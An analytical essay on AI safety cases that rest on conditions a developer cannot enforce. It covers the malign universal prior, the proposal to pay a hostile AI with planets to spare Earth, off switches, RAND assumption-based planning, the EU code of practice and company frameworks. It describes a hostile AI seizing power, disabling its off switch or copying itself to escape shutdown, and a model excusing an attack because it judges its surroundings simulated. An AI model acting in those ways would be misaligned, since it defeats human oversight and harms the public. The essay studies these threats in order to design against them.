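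He made a further argument about credibility when discussing the related worry that an AI might imagine a hostile superintelligence in dangerous detail. He thinks a concern that AI researchers will dismiss as crazy needs stronger support than usual. Otherwise they will learn to ignore any warning that sounds crazy, including the correct ones. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't prioritize explaining this worry to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

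The test incidents of 2026 support Christiano's view of priorities. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a contractor misled the models about their surroundings without any simulator. An operator who can spare only one engineer should assign them to check the firewall.

This is an argument about what to work on first. It doesn't justify a company writing "nobody will simulate our model" in a safety case, because low priority isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

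### The universal prior

A more mathematical version of the worry concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program that is ten bits shorter therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, however slowly it runs. The forecast is the weighted average of these programs' predictions.

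Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains Christiano's argument that outsiders could influence this vote. Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. Those beings could realise that their universe's output counts as a prediction somewhere else. They could then keep the output accurate until an important decision comes up, and then make it misleading. Xu guesses that specifying a universe with such beings takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The observations leading up to an important decision might contain a million bytes, so specifying the universe would add little to the length of a program that fits them.

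Xu argues that beings with opposite aims need not cancel each other out, because the simplest universe may well dominate the vote and beings in few universes will care about any given decision. Beings in a hundred equally influential universes could also take turns, with those in each universe interfering 1 per cent of the time.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. In its example, people ask an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight an alien neighbour or if they give up territory. On any normal calculation, they should fight. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute to run, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. It expects the simulators to show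 it a happy president if it recommends giving up territory, so it predicts that the president will be happier if they do.

One sceptic doubts that beings inside a program could do this. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate anyone who does. The beings would have to try to influence a practical substitute instead. A practical method has to favour programs that finish quickly, but theirs has to run a whole universe until life evolves and then simulate a second universe. They would also be simulating a procedure that runs their own program, which in turn simulates the procedure, and each nested simulation would run more slowly than the one before. By the time their simulation reached the decision they wanted to influence, that decision might already be in their past.

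One reply to the sceptic is that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without first practising on a replica of it.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly withdraws another skeptic's objection. Its author used to think that the universal prior was just good reasoning, so that if it gave serious weight to simulators, people should too. The author now sees a flaw in the prior. It doesn't assume that it is being run on a computer inside the universe, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than the middle of a star. The hypothesis that simulators care only about decision-makers would explain the data's source simply, which gives that hypothesis an undeserved advantage.

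The author still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. The author isn't sure the question has any practical relevance to AI safety. A company that uses ordinary machine learning can probably leave the question to theorists.

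### Ten planets for sparing one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) offers a more generous version of Nelson's hope that simulations might protect people. Matolcsi supposes that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and that our descendants settle much of the universe. They then simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI, and watch what happens when an AI takes over. They give the AI ten real planets if it leaves people alive and free on Earth and alters its own code so that it will never harm them; otherwise it can expect at most a server to run on.

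Now imagine that a hostile AI takes over in the real world. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if it isn't. Let s be its probability of being in such a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare Earth when

10s > 1 − s,

which means whenever s is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI in the earlier example would accept easily if it reasoned by self-indication, since its s would be 99.99 per cent. By self-sampling its s would be 1 per cent, and our descendants would have to offer more than 99 planets.

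An AI that wants only to survive might agree to much more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. If it merely spared people, it would get a 50 per cent chance of survival, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, it would get at most 25 per cent.

Sparing Earth might lose the AI more than one planet, however. Turning Earth into a factory might let the AI spread into space sooner, and Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi thinks our descendants could still compensate the AI, because even with alien competitors it would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe in a year's delay. He doesn't claim the scheme is dependable. The AI might kill a great many people while seizing power, or refuse to take simulations seriously.

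### What Soares disputes

Nate Soares of MIRI had already argued against weaker versions of the idea, and he objected to this one in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He argued that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that cares about the universe beyond its senses will decide based on what it gains and loses overall, not on how many copies of it exist. A sane AI that cares about its copies' experiences will see the scheme as a threat and ignore it. The plan would then need an AI that is irrational in exactly the right way, and Soares sees no reason to think that is easier to build than one that shares human goals.

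Matolcsi answers that he is offering a payment, not making a threat, and that he would treat even uncooperative AIs well. He grants that an ideally rational AI would care only about the size of the payment. But the first AI to take over may not be ideally rational, and running the simulations takes few resources compared with the planets.

The remaining possibility is a trade in which people in worlds where things went well pay AIs in worlds where they didn't. Soares doubts that the successful worlds could afford it. He distinguishes a person's uncertainty from the share of possible futures that turn out well. Someone might put humanity's chances at 20 per cent because she doesn't know how hard the problem is, even if almost every future ends the same way. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, only one future in about 38 billion trillion succeeds. Even if its inhabitants gave up everything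 they owned, they could barely buy the others a single star.

Matolcsi does not believe the odds are that long, and asks why anyone who did would work on AI safety. Soares replies that he acts for the worlds where his choices make a difference. He adds that the survivors would have a vast number of lost civilisations to rescue, and that other bidders might offer the AI a better deal.

Soares had argued that the survivors couldn't tell which hostile AIs had existed and would waste resources on ones that merely might have. While working out the terms of a bet with his opponent, he conceded that this was wrong. The survivors could, for example, wait until a nearby species was about to launch a hostile AI and use that AI as their sample. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to selling humanity to local aliens, and he expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

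### Relying on somebody to simulate

Matolcsi's argument requires somebody to simulate AIs like the company's model. This seems much easier to satisfy than the assumption in the company's safety argument that nobody simulates the model, because it would take only one willing group with enough planets among all the people who will ever live.

But one commenter suggests that a hostile AI, once it had won, could run its own simulations in which AIs do well by ignoring humanity, so that its younger self would have nothing to fear. If hostile AIs usually win, they will have more resources than the friendly simulators, though Matolcsi thinks they would find it hard to outbid people who badly want to save Earth. The friendly offers have to outweigh all other offers combined, and nobody on Earth can count either kind.

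It is also hard to see how anyone could promise to take part. Matolcsi says he would put a lot of his own resources into the scheme. Other commenters reply that nothing he does today can bind the person he becomes after the danger has passed. One compares him to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi accepts that he can't bind himself, but he wants to make the promise because he fears that his later self, safe for a million years, will think of better uses for ten planets. He hopes his later self would give up a very small share of a vast fortune to keep his word.

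Anthropic's pledge to pause had the same weakness, but the public could see Anthropic drop it. The people whom Matolcsi wants to save would be in a different world from those who must keep the promise. They could never find out whether anyone had kept it, and no court or auditor could help them. Such a promise meets none of the four conditions for an enforceable assumption, so a reviewer should give it no credit, however sincere its makers are.

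The promise might influence an AI even if nobody keeps it, because the AI has to act on its own estimate of whether anyone will. Matolcsi says he published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people would go through with it. However, an AI clever enough to take over the world may also be good at judging whether people will keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

### What a designer can change

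Since the company can't enforce the assumption, it has to design the model so that the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Arbital suggests that an AI that isn't fully autonomous shouldn't think about distant superintelligences at all, and that ideally alarms would go off if it started to. No known task requires a limited AI to think about them. Christiano considers the attempt futile because a sophisticated AI will probably think of anything that people can. An AI asked why we have never found alien life would come close to the subject without further prompting. Language models also learn from public text, including the writings of Nelson, Yudkowsky and Matolcsi. The company could remove those pages from the training data, but it would struggle to show that the model would never come up with the idea itself.

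Another possibility is an AI that can think about simulators but always acts as if it were the original. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* gives a reason an AI might choose to do this. Decisions in the real world usually affect far more than decisions in a small simulation. If an AI is 99.99 per cent sure that it is a copy, but its choice matters a million times as much if it is the original, the original's situation gets a weight of 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100, against about 1 for the copy's, so the AI should act as if the world were real. The oracle went wrong because people had asked it only for a probability, which leaves out how much each case matters.

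That reasoning fails if the simulators offer enough, which is why Matolcsi has them offer ten planets. It also fails for an AI that is still learning what to value by watching people. A simulator could place copies of the AI among imitation people who want something else, and the AI wouldn't yet know enough about its own goals to judge whether the real or the simulated case mattered more. So the company would want a fixed rule that the AI ignores simulation hypotheses from the start of its training, but nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses the rule should cover.

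Even a rough version would have a practical benefit. A model that treats every environment as real should behave in tests much as it does in use, and it couldn't excuse an attack on a company by deciding that the company is fictional. But it would also ignore Matolcsi's offer, so if it turned hostile, the prospect of ten planets would give it no reason to spare Earth.

The remaining option is a stop that works whatever the AI believes. If an AI obeys "stop" only when it believes that its programmers sent the order and meant it, anyone who can change that belief can cancel the order. A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem. Arbital similarly suggests making some checks depend directly on an input that people on the spot can produce themselves. The switch meets Yudkowsky's standard, because a million copies elsewhere don't change what it does to the machine on Earth. It also suits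 Christiano's weak form of the problem, where people must be able to step in and correct errors.

The switch again depends on some familiar assumptions. Somebody must notice the trouble and press it in time, and the AI must not have already copied itself elsewhere. An AI that expects a simulator to reward it for finishing a task also has a reason to disable the switch, so the company must install the switch on equipment the AI can't reach. But these assumptions are about the company's own staff and machines, and the company can test them by pressing the switch.

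## What to do with a condition nobody can enforce

An off switch lets the hypothetical company stop assuming that nobody will simulate its model. Most assumptions about conduct it cannot control have no remedy as simple. For example, a rival may train a copy of the model on conversations bought from a reseller, and the company can neither prevent this through the model's design nor stop the sale. It still has to decide what to say about such a copy in its safety argument, and whether to release the model at all.

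### Five options

The best outcome is an argument that works whether or not the condition holds. If A is the condition and H is the harm, the operator shows both that

A → not H, and (not A) → not H.

Nobody then needs to know how likely A is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has roughly this structure. Its first line of defence is to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. Its second treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can reach, in case the training failed. Building both takes more work, and the second usually makes the system less useful. An operator who claims that the argument works either way should also have tested the second line with the first deliberately broken, for example on a model trained to misbehave.

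If the operator can't rule out harm when condition A fails, it may be able to limit the harm. It could leave the model's most advanced hacking skills out of the public version, so that nobody could copy them directly. It would then have to make the weaker claim that a copy could do only limited damage. It would also have to test that claim by training a copy itself, since Anthropic found that general reasoning carries over to copies.

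Narrowing the claim is easier because it changes only the document. The company can say that its own service won't enable a large attack and report the risk from copies separately, with an estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* narrows its subject in this way by leaving out "structural risks". These arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented them. The stated reason is that they are much harder for a developer to address and often need new norms or institutions. Leaving them out is fair in a research plan, but if every developer's safety case did so, none would cover the harm that developers cause by racing one another.

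Suppose the company estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.05 per cent from its own service and 3 per cent from copies. A safety case about the service alone would meet a threshold of 0.1 per cent while leaving out 98 per cent of the risk. The narrow claim is honest if the 3 per cent appears next to it in the summary that the board and the regulator read. If the company has no basis for a figure, it should say so and give a range.

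The operator can also watch for the condition to fail and have a response ready. This works only if

time to notice + time to respond < time until harm.

A company can often cancel a stolen password in time, but it can't recall published weights. Monitoring also costs money for as long as the system is in use. A response plan that nobody has rehearsed deserves little credit in a safety argument.

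The last option is not to proceed, in which case the company loses its revenue and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. The company also has to be clear about what it is giving up, because a model used only internally produces no conversations for a reseller to sell, but a thief can still take its weights. Refusing to proceed is the right choice when the harm would be intolerable and none of the other options reduces the risk enough. The company should then name the finding that would change its mind, so that others can tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

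### A method from army planning

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, RAND developed a way to deal with such conditions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, in which planners start from the assumptions in an existing plan and ask which could fail. The usual method was to extend current trends into a likely future, which fails when the future is very uncertain.

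Dewar explains the steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio in his 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. The planner first lists the assumptions and picks out those that are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success rests on them, and also vulnerable. The guest's being free that evening is load-bearing. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. For each such assumption the planner then looks for three things:

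- Signposts, which are warnings that the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain.
- Shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table.
- Hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow a car if yours broke down.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail before a date the planner has set. Without such a date, every assumption is vulnerable. The planner considers what could happen rather than predicting what will. To encourage this kind of thinking, Dewar and colleagues told Army officers and RAND analysts to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the army was for. Each question revealed a change that the person asking thought possible, such as the United Nations having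 gained the troops to enforce its own sanctions.

The hypothetical company could apply the method to its assumption that nobody will offer an unprotected copy of its model in the next six months.

| Step | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Is it load-bearing? | Yes, for the claim that the company's technology won't enable a large attack |
| How could it fail? | A rival trains on bought conversations; a customer publishes its logs; somebody leaks a copy that a rival had kept private |
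| Signposts | Resellers advertise the model's conversations; an unprotected model does as well as the company's on hacking tests that it has never published |
| Shaping actions | Hide the model's full reasoning; offer the strongest version only to customers it has checked |
| Hedging actions | Let software makers, banks and hospitals use the model to find and repair their own flaws before the public release |

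Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be genuine and unambiguous. An unprotected model that scores high on the hacking tests might be a copy, or its developer might have built it independently. An attacker could use it either way, so the company would do better to watch for hacking ability than to spend weeks establishing where the model came from.

The hedge in the last row is an example of what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls societal readiness, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences so that bad actors can't do severe harm even if they get hold of a dangerous ability. The hedge doesn't depend on any rival's restraint, but it assumes that hospitals will install the repairs. That is also an assumption about conduct, although the company can at least ask the hospitals whether they have.

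RAND also has a rule for which actions to consider now and which can wait. An action can wait if there will be enough warning to complete it, or if the organisation could still act quickly enough after a failure that came without warning. If hospitals need four months to repair their software and a copy could appear without warning, the repairs can't wait. The company can wait to decide whom to telephone when a copy appears, though writing the list would take only an afternoon.

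Dewar and colleagues, who invented the method, say that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and Dewar accepts that prevented surprises are hard to count. In late 2000 he pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed a booming economy. The market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar says the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

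The method is also harder to apply to a safety argument, because it doesn't include a standard for how much remaining risk should lead an AI company not to release a model. Army planners don't have a similar option. An army will always need some plan, so a planner who finds a weak assumption looks for a better plan.

### What the EU code requires

European rules already oblige some companies to write down part of this. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission published the final code in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant chapter with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these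 duties.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification in point (1) would no longer hold". A separate measure requires the report to explain the signatory's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

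After release, the signatory should update the report if it has grounds to, for example because one of the listed conditions has come about. It should do so within "a reasonable amount of time" of becoming aware of those grounds. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months even without such grounds, with some exceptions. The chapter also requires monitoring after release, for example of public forums, software repositories and known malware. In RAND's terms, the signatory has to name the ways its argument could fail and keep some signposts.

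The weak point is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". A provider could hardly leave out the theft of its model, but it could easily leave out simulation by a distant superintelligence, and few regulators would object. The chapter also doesn't require a probability for each condition, so a provider could list "a rival copies the model" without saying how likely it thinks this is.

But a provider can't always list a condition and carry on. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a signatory that can reasonably foresee its model's risks soon becoming unacceptable to act before it proceeds, if necessary by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The signatory's safety margin must also allow for people circumventing or deactivating the safeguards. Both duties concern risks "stemming from the model". That arguably includes risks from an unprotected copy, but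 probably not from an equivalent model that a rival builds independently. The provider's narrow claim can therefore hold even though the public is still exposed to the rival's model.

### What companies write down

Most companies disclose much less about their assumptions in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review by researchers at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The highest overall score was 34 per cent, for Anthropic, and the median was 18 per cent. One criterion was whether a company sets out the assumptions that its measures against loss of control depend on. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on it, and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent.

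That criterion covers only the danger that an AI escapes human control, so it doesn't show whether the companies state their assumptions about thieves or rivals. Ten of the twelve also scored 10 per cent or less on a more relevant criterion, monitoring changes outside the company that affect risk, such as more capable attackers. Google DeepMind and Meta did better, and Meta notes in its framework that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse over time. The other ten promise to test their models but hardly mention monitoring outside conditions.

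The reviewers scored documents, so a company might do more or less than it has written. They also accept that scoring involves judgement. Frameworks change too, and Anthropic rewrote its own two months later. But an outsider who has only the framework can't check an assumption that isn't in it.

### When a rival has no safeguards

Some frameworks contain a different kind of assumption, that other people are already behaving badly. The reviewers found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's clause, which predates the February 2026 rewrite, applied when another developer had a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little risk, and said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Meta's framework has a similar effect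 because it applies to models that "uniquely enable" a threat, and a model no longer does so once a rival releases another that enables the same threat.

If anyone can download a model that has no safeguards and will explain how to attack a hospital's network, refusing to tell a paying customer the same thing protects hardly anyone and may inconvenience a programmer who is defending the hospital.

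But the reasoning depends on several assumptions about other people. The rival's model must be as good as the company's at the particular dangerous task, and its safeguards must be as weak as they look from outside. The people who would misuse the company's model must be able and willing to use the rival's instead. The rival's model must also stay unprotected, although a developer that runs its model on its own servers could quickly add filters.

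The clause also works badly when several companies have one. Suppose two developers each have a model that could help with a large attack, and the yearly chance of such an attack is as follows.

| Who keeps safeguards | Chance of a large attack |
|---|---|
| Both developers | 0.1% |
| One developer | 2.0% |
| Neither | 2.2% |

Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, the other can truthfully say that dropping its own would add only 0.2 percentage points to the risk. After both have dropped them, restoring both sets would remove 2.1 points, but either developer acting alone would remove only 0.2, so neither has much reason to go first. The SaferAI reviewers warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across developers in this way.

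The EU code contains a narrower exemption that avoids part of the problem. A signatory doesn't have to follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Nobody can recall the downloadable model, so the provider doesn't have to guess what a rival will do. The provider still has to compare the right abilities, because a model can be less capable than an open one overall but better at hacking.

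A company that uses a marginal-risk clause should publish the total risk as well as the amount it adds. In the example, "We add 0.2 points" and "the chance of a large attack is now 2.2 per cent" are both true, but a government can see that it has a problem only from the second.

### The case against a strict standard

A strict standard would be that no safety argument may rely on an uncontrolled assumption. One can argue that this asks too much, in four premises:

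1. Every safety argument has to trust somebody.
2. There is no end to the rare things that people might do, and a strict standard would have operators spend all their effort on them.
3. People who make decisions need probabilities more than guarantees.
4. Waiting for a better argument has costs of its own.

Every safety argument does rely on trusting someone, since even a power switch needs somebody to press it. That would defeat a standard that forbade every assumption about people, but the standard above permits assumptions that the operator can enforce. The company may therefore trust a dozen listed engineers whom it tests every few months, without also trusting everyone who might buy its customers' conversations.

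A critic can also object that the engineers' firewall protects nothing if a government seizes the data centre, and the company can't enforce the assumption that no government will. Almost any argument about a real system depends on a few conditions like this, so the objection succeeds against a literal reading of the standard. A workable version would let an operator keep such a condition if the operator states it, shows that it has tried the other options, and weakens its claim to match.

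The worry about rare possibilities is partly about how people should spend their working time, and on that point it is right. Dewar says that planners can't prepare for every eventuality, and gives a meteorite hitting the restaurant as an example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise puts off the more speculative risks. But writing a condition down takes only a minute and doesn't commit anybody to studying it. One safeguard can also cover many strange conditions. For example, a switch that cuts the power works whether the AI has been misled by a simulator or by a typing error.

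Putting probabilities on everything doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Suppose an analyst gives a bizarre event a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which is 8,000 expected deaths. An ordinary failure with a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people comes to only 10. If the analyst had given the bizarre event a one-in-a-billion chance, it would come to 8 and rank below the ordinary failure. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, so the company's priorities would depend on the analyst's arbitrary choice between them.

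Dewar and colleagues, however, advise against removing an assumption from the list too early because it seems unlikely to fail. The US Army's plans once assumed that it would have large forces in Europe. Planners could think of several ways for that to change, including a European request to leave. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible of these, but it is what happened. The objection therefore justifies spending little time on improbable conditions, but not deleting them.

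The critic has a strong case on probabilities. "The model is safe if nobody copies it" doesn't help a minister deciding whether to allow the release. She needs to know how likely copying is and how bad it would be. The SaferAI reviewers add that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still accepts some through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find that level of risk hard to challenge.

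The best reply is that a numerical estimate of how strangers will behave often has no basis. The EPA rejected the claim that markers would make drilling into nuclear waste 99 per cent less likely, partly for that reason. An unsupported number can also do more harm than an admitted gap, because people use it in calculations. However, this is a reason to avoid bad estimates, not to give up estimating. The company can give the minister the conditional guarantee, the damage if the condition fails, and the probability of failure at which she ought to change her mind. She can then judge whether the real probability could be that high, even if nobody knows what it is. The objection is right about what a decision-maker needs, but the conditional guarantee is still part of the answer.

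Delay is the hardest objection to answer in general, because the answer depends on the numbers. Suppose releasing a model would save 1,000 lives a month through better medicine, but would carry a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Waiting six months would mean 6,000 deaths that the release could have prevented. The wait is justified if the extra work done in that time removes the risk altogether, which saves 10,000 lives on average, but not if it only halves the risk, which saves 5,000.

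*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on measures that developers can quickly apply to the systems they already build, although these measures have "rough edges". It does so because, while other research approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees, it is unclear whether they will be ready in time. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030.

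Defenders of a strict standard reply that a company can release a medicine model next year but can't undo a catastrophe. This is persuasive for most losses from delay, such as revenue and convenience, but not for the patients who die in the meantime. A better reply is that the argument from delay usually also relies on conduct the company can't control, because it assumes that rivals will press ahead whatever the company does. If they would also wait, the losses from delay are smaller than the company thinks. The argument from delay succeeds against a standard that requires a company to stop without specifying what would let it start again. It is much weaker against a delay of known length for a specific piece of work, such as four months for hospitals to repair their software.

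### Worst cases and estimates

These disputes are between two policies. One is to reason from the worst case, which means assuming that every uncontrolled condition will fail and asking whether the result is tolerable. The other is to estimate risk by weighting the harm from each outcome by its probability and comparing the total with a limit.

Suppose the company can release either of two versions of its model. The full version has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody copies it and a 10 per cent chance if somebody does. The reduced version lacks the dangerous skills and has a 0.3 per cent chance in both cases. Someone who considers only the worst case would pick the reduced version, since 0.3 is less than 10. Someone who estimates the chance of copying could pick either version, depending on the estimate.

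| Chance that somebody copies the model | Risk with the full version | Risk with the reduced version | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.3% | Full |
| 3% | 0.31% | 0.3% | Reduced, barely |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.3% | Reduced |

The two policies differ only if the chance of copying is below about 2.9 per cent. An estimator who prefers the full version therefore needs evidence that the chance is that low, and it is hard to imagine what that evidence would be after the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. If the risk were instead a mistake by the company's own staff, a few hundred drills could provide the evidence.

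Yudkowsky and Kerckhoffs favour assuming the worst case, at least for a system's main line of defence. The EU code also tends toward this approach, giving the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment of the risk. The weakness of worst-case reasoning is that if both versions of the model could lead to the same catastrophe, it treats them as equally bad, even if one is a thousand times less likely to do so.

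The EU code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though they may do this in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The SaferAI reviewers want companies to also state the largest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. Estimating risks lets a company compare a strange danger with an ordinary one and see how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk, but it also gives the company many chances to choose a convenient number.

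In practice most people mix the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for AI systems that could plausibly arise over the next several steps up in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones. It assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. Within those limits it is pessimistic, and lets testers know every safeguard in advance or attack a version with looser ones, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

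It is sensible to estimate the chance of failure where the operator has records, and to assume failure where it has only an impression of how strangers behave. But an estimate can replace a guarantee only if the company has said how much risk is too much. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI reviewed set a limit that combined probability with severity, so a company relying on an estimate would have had nothing to compare it with.
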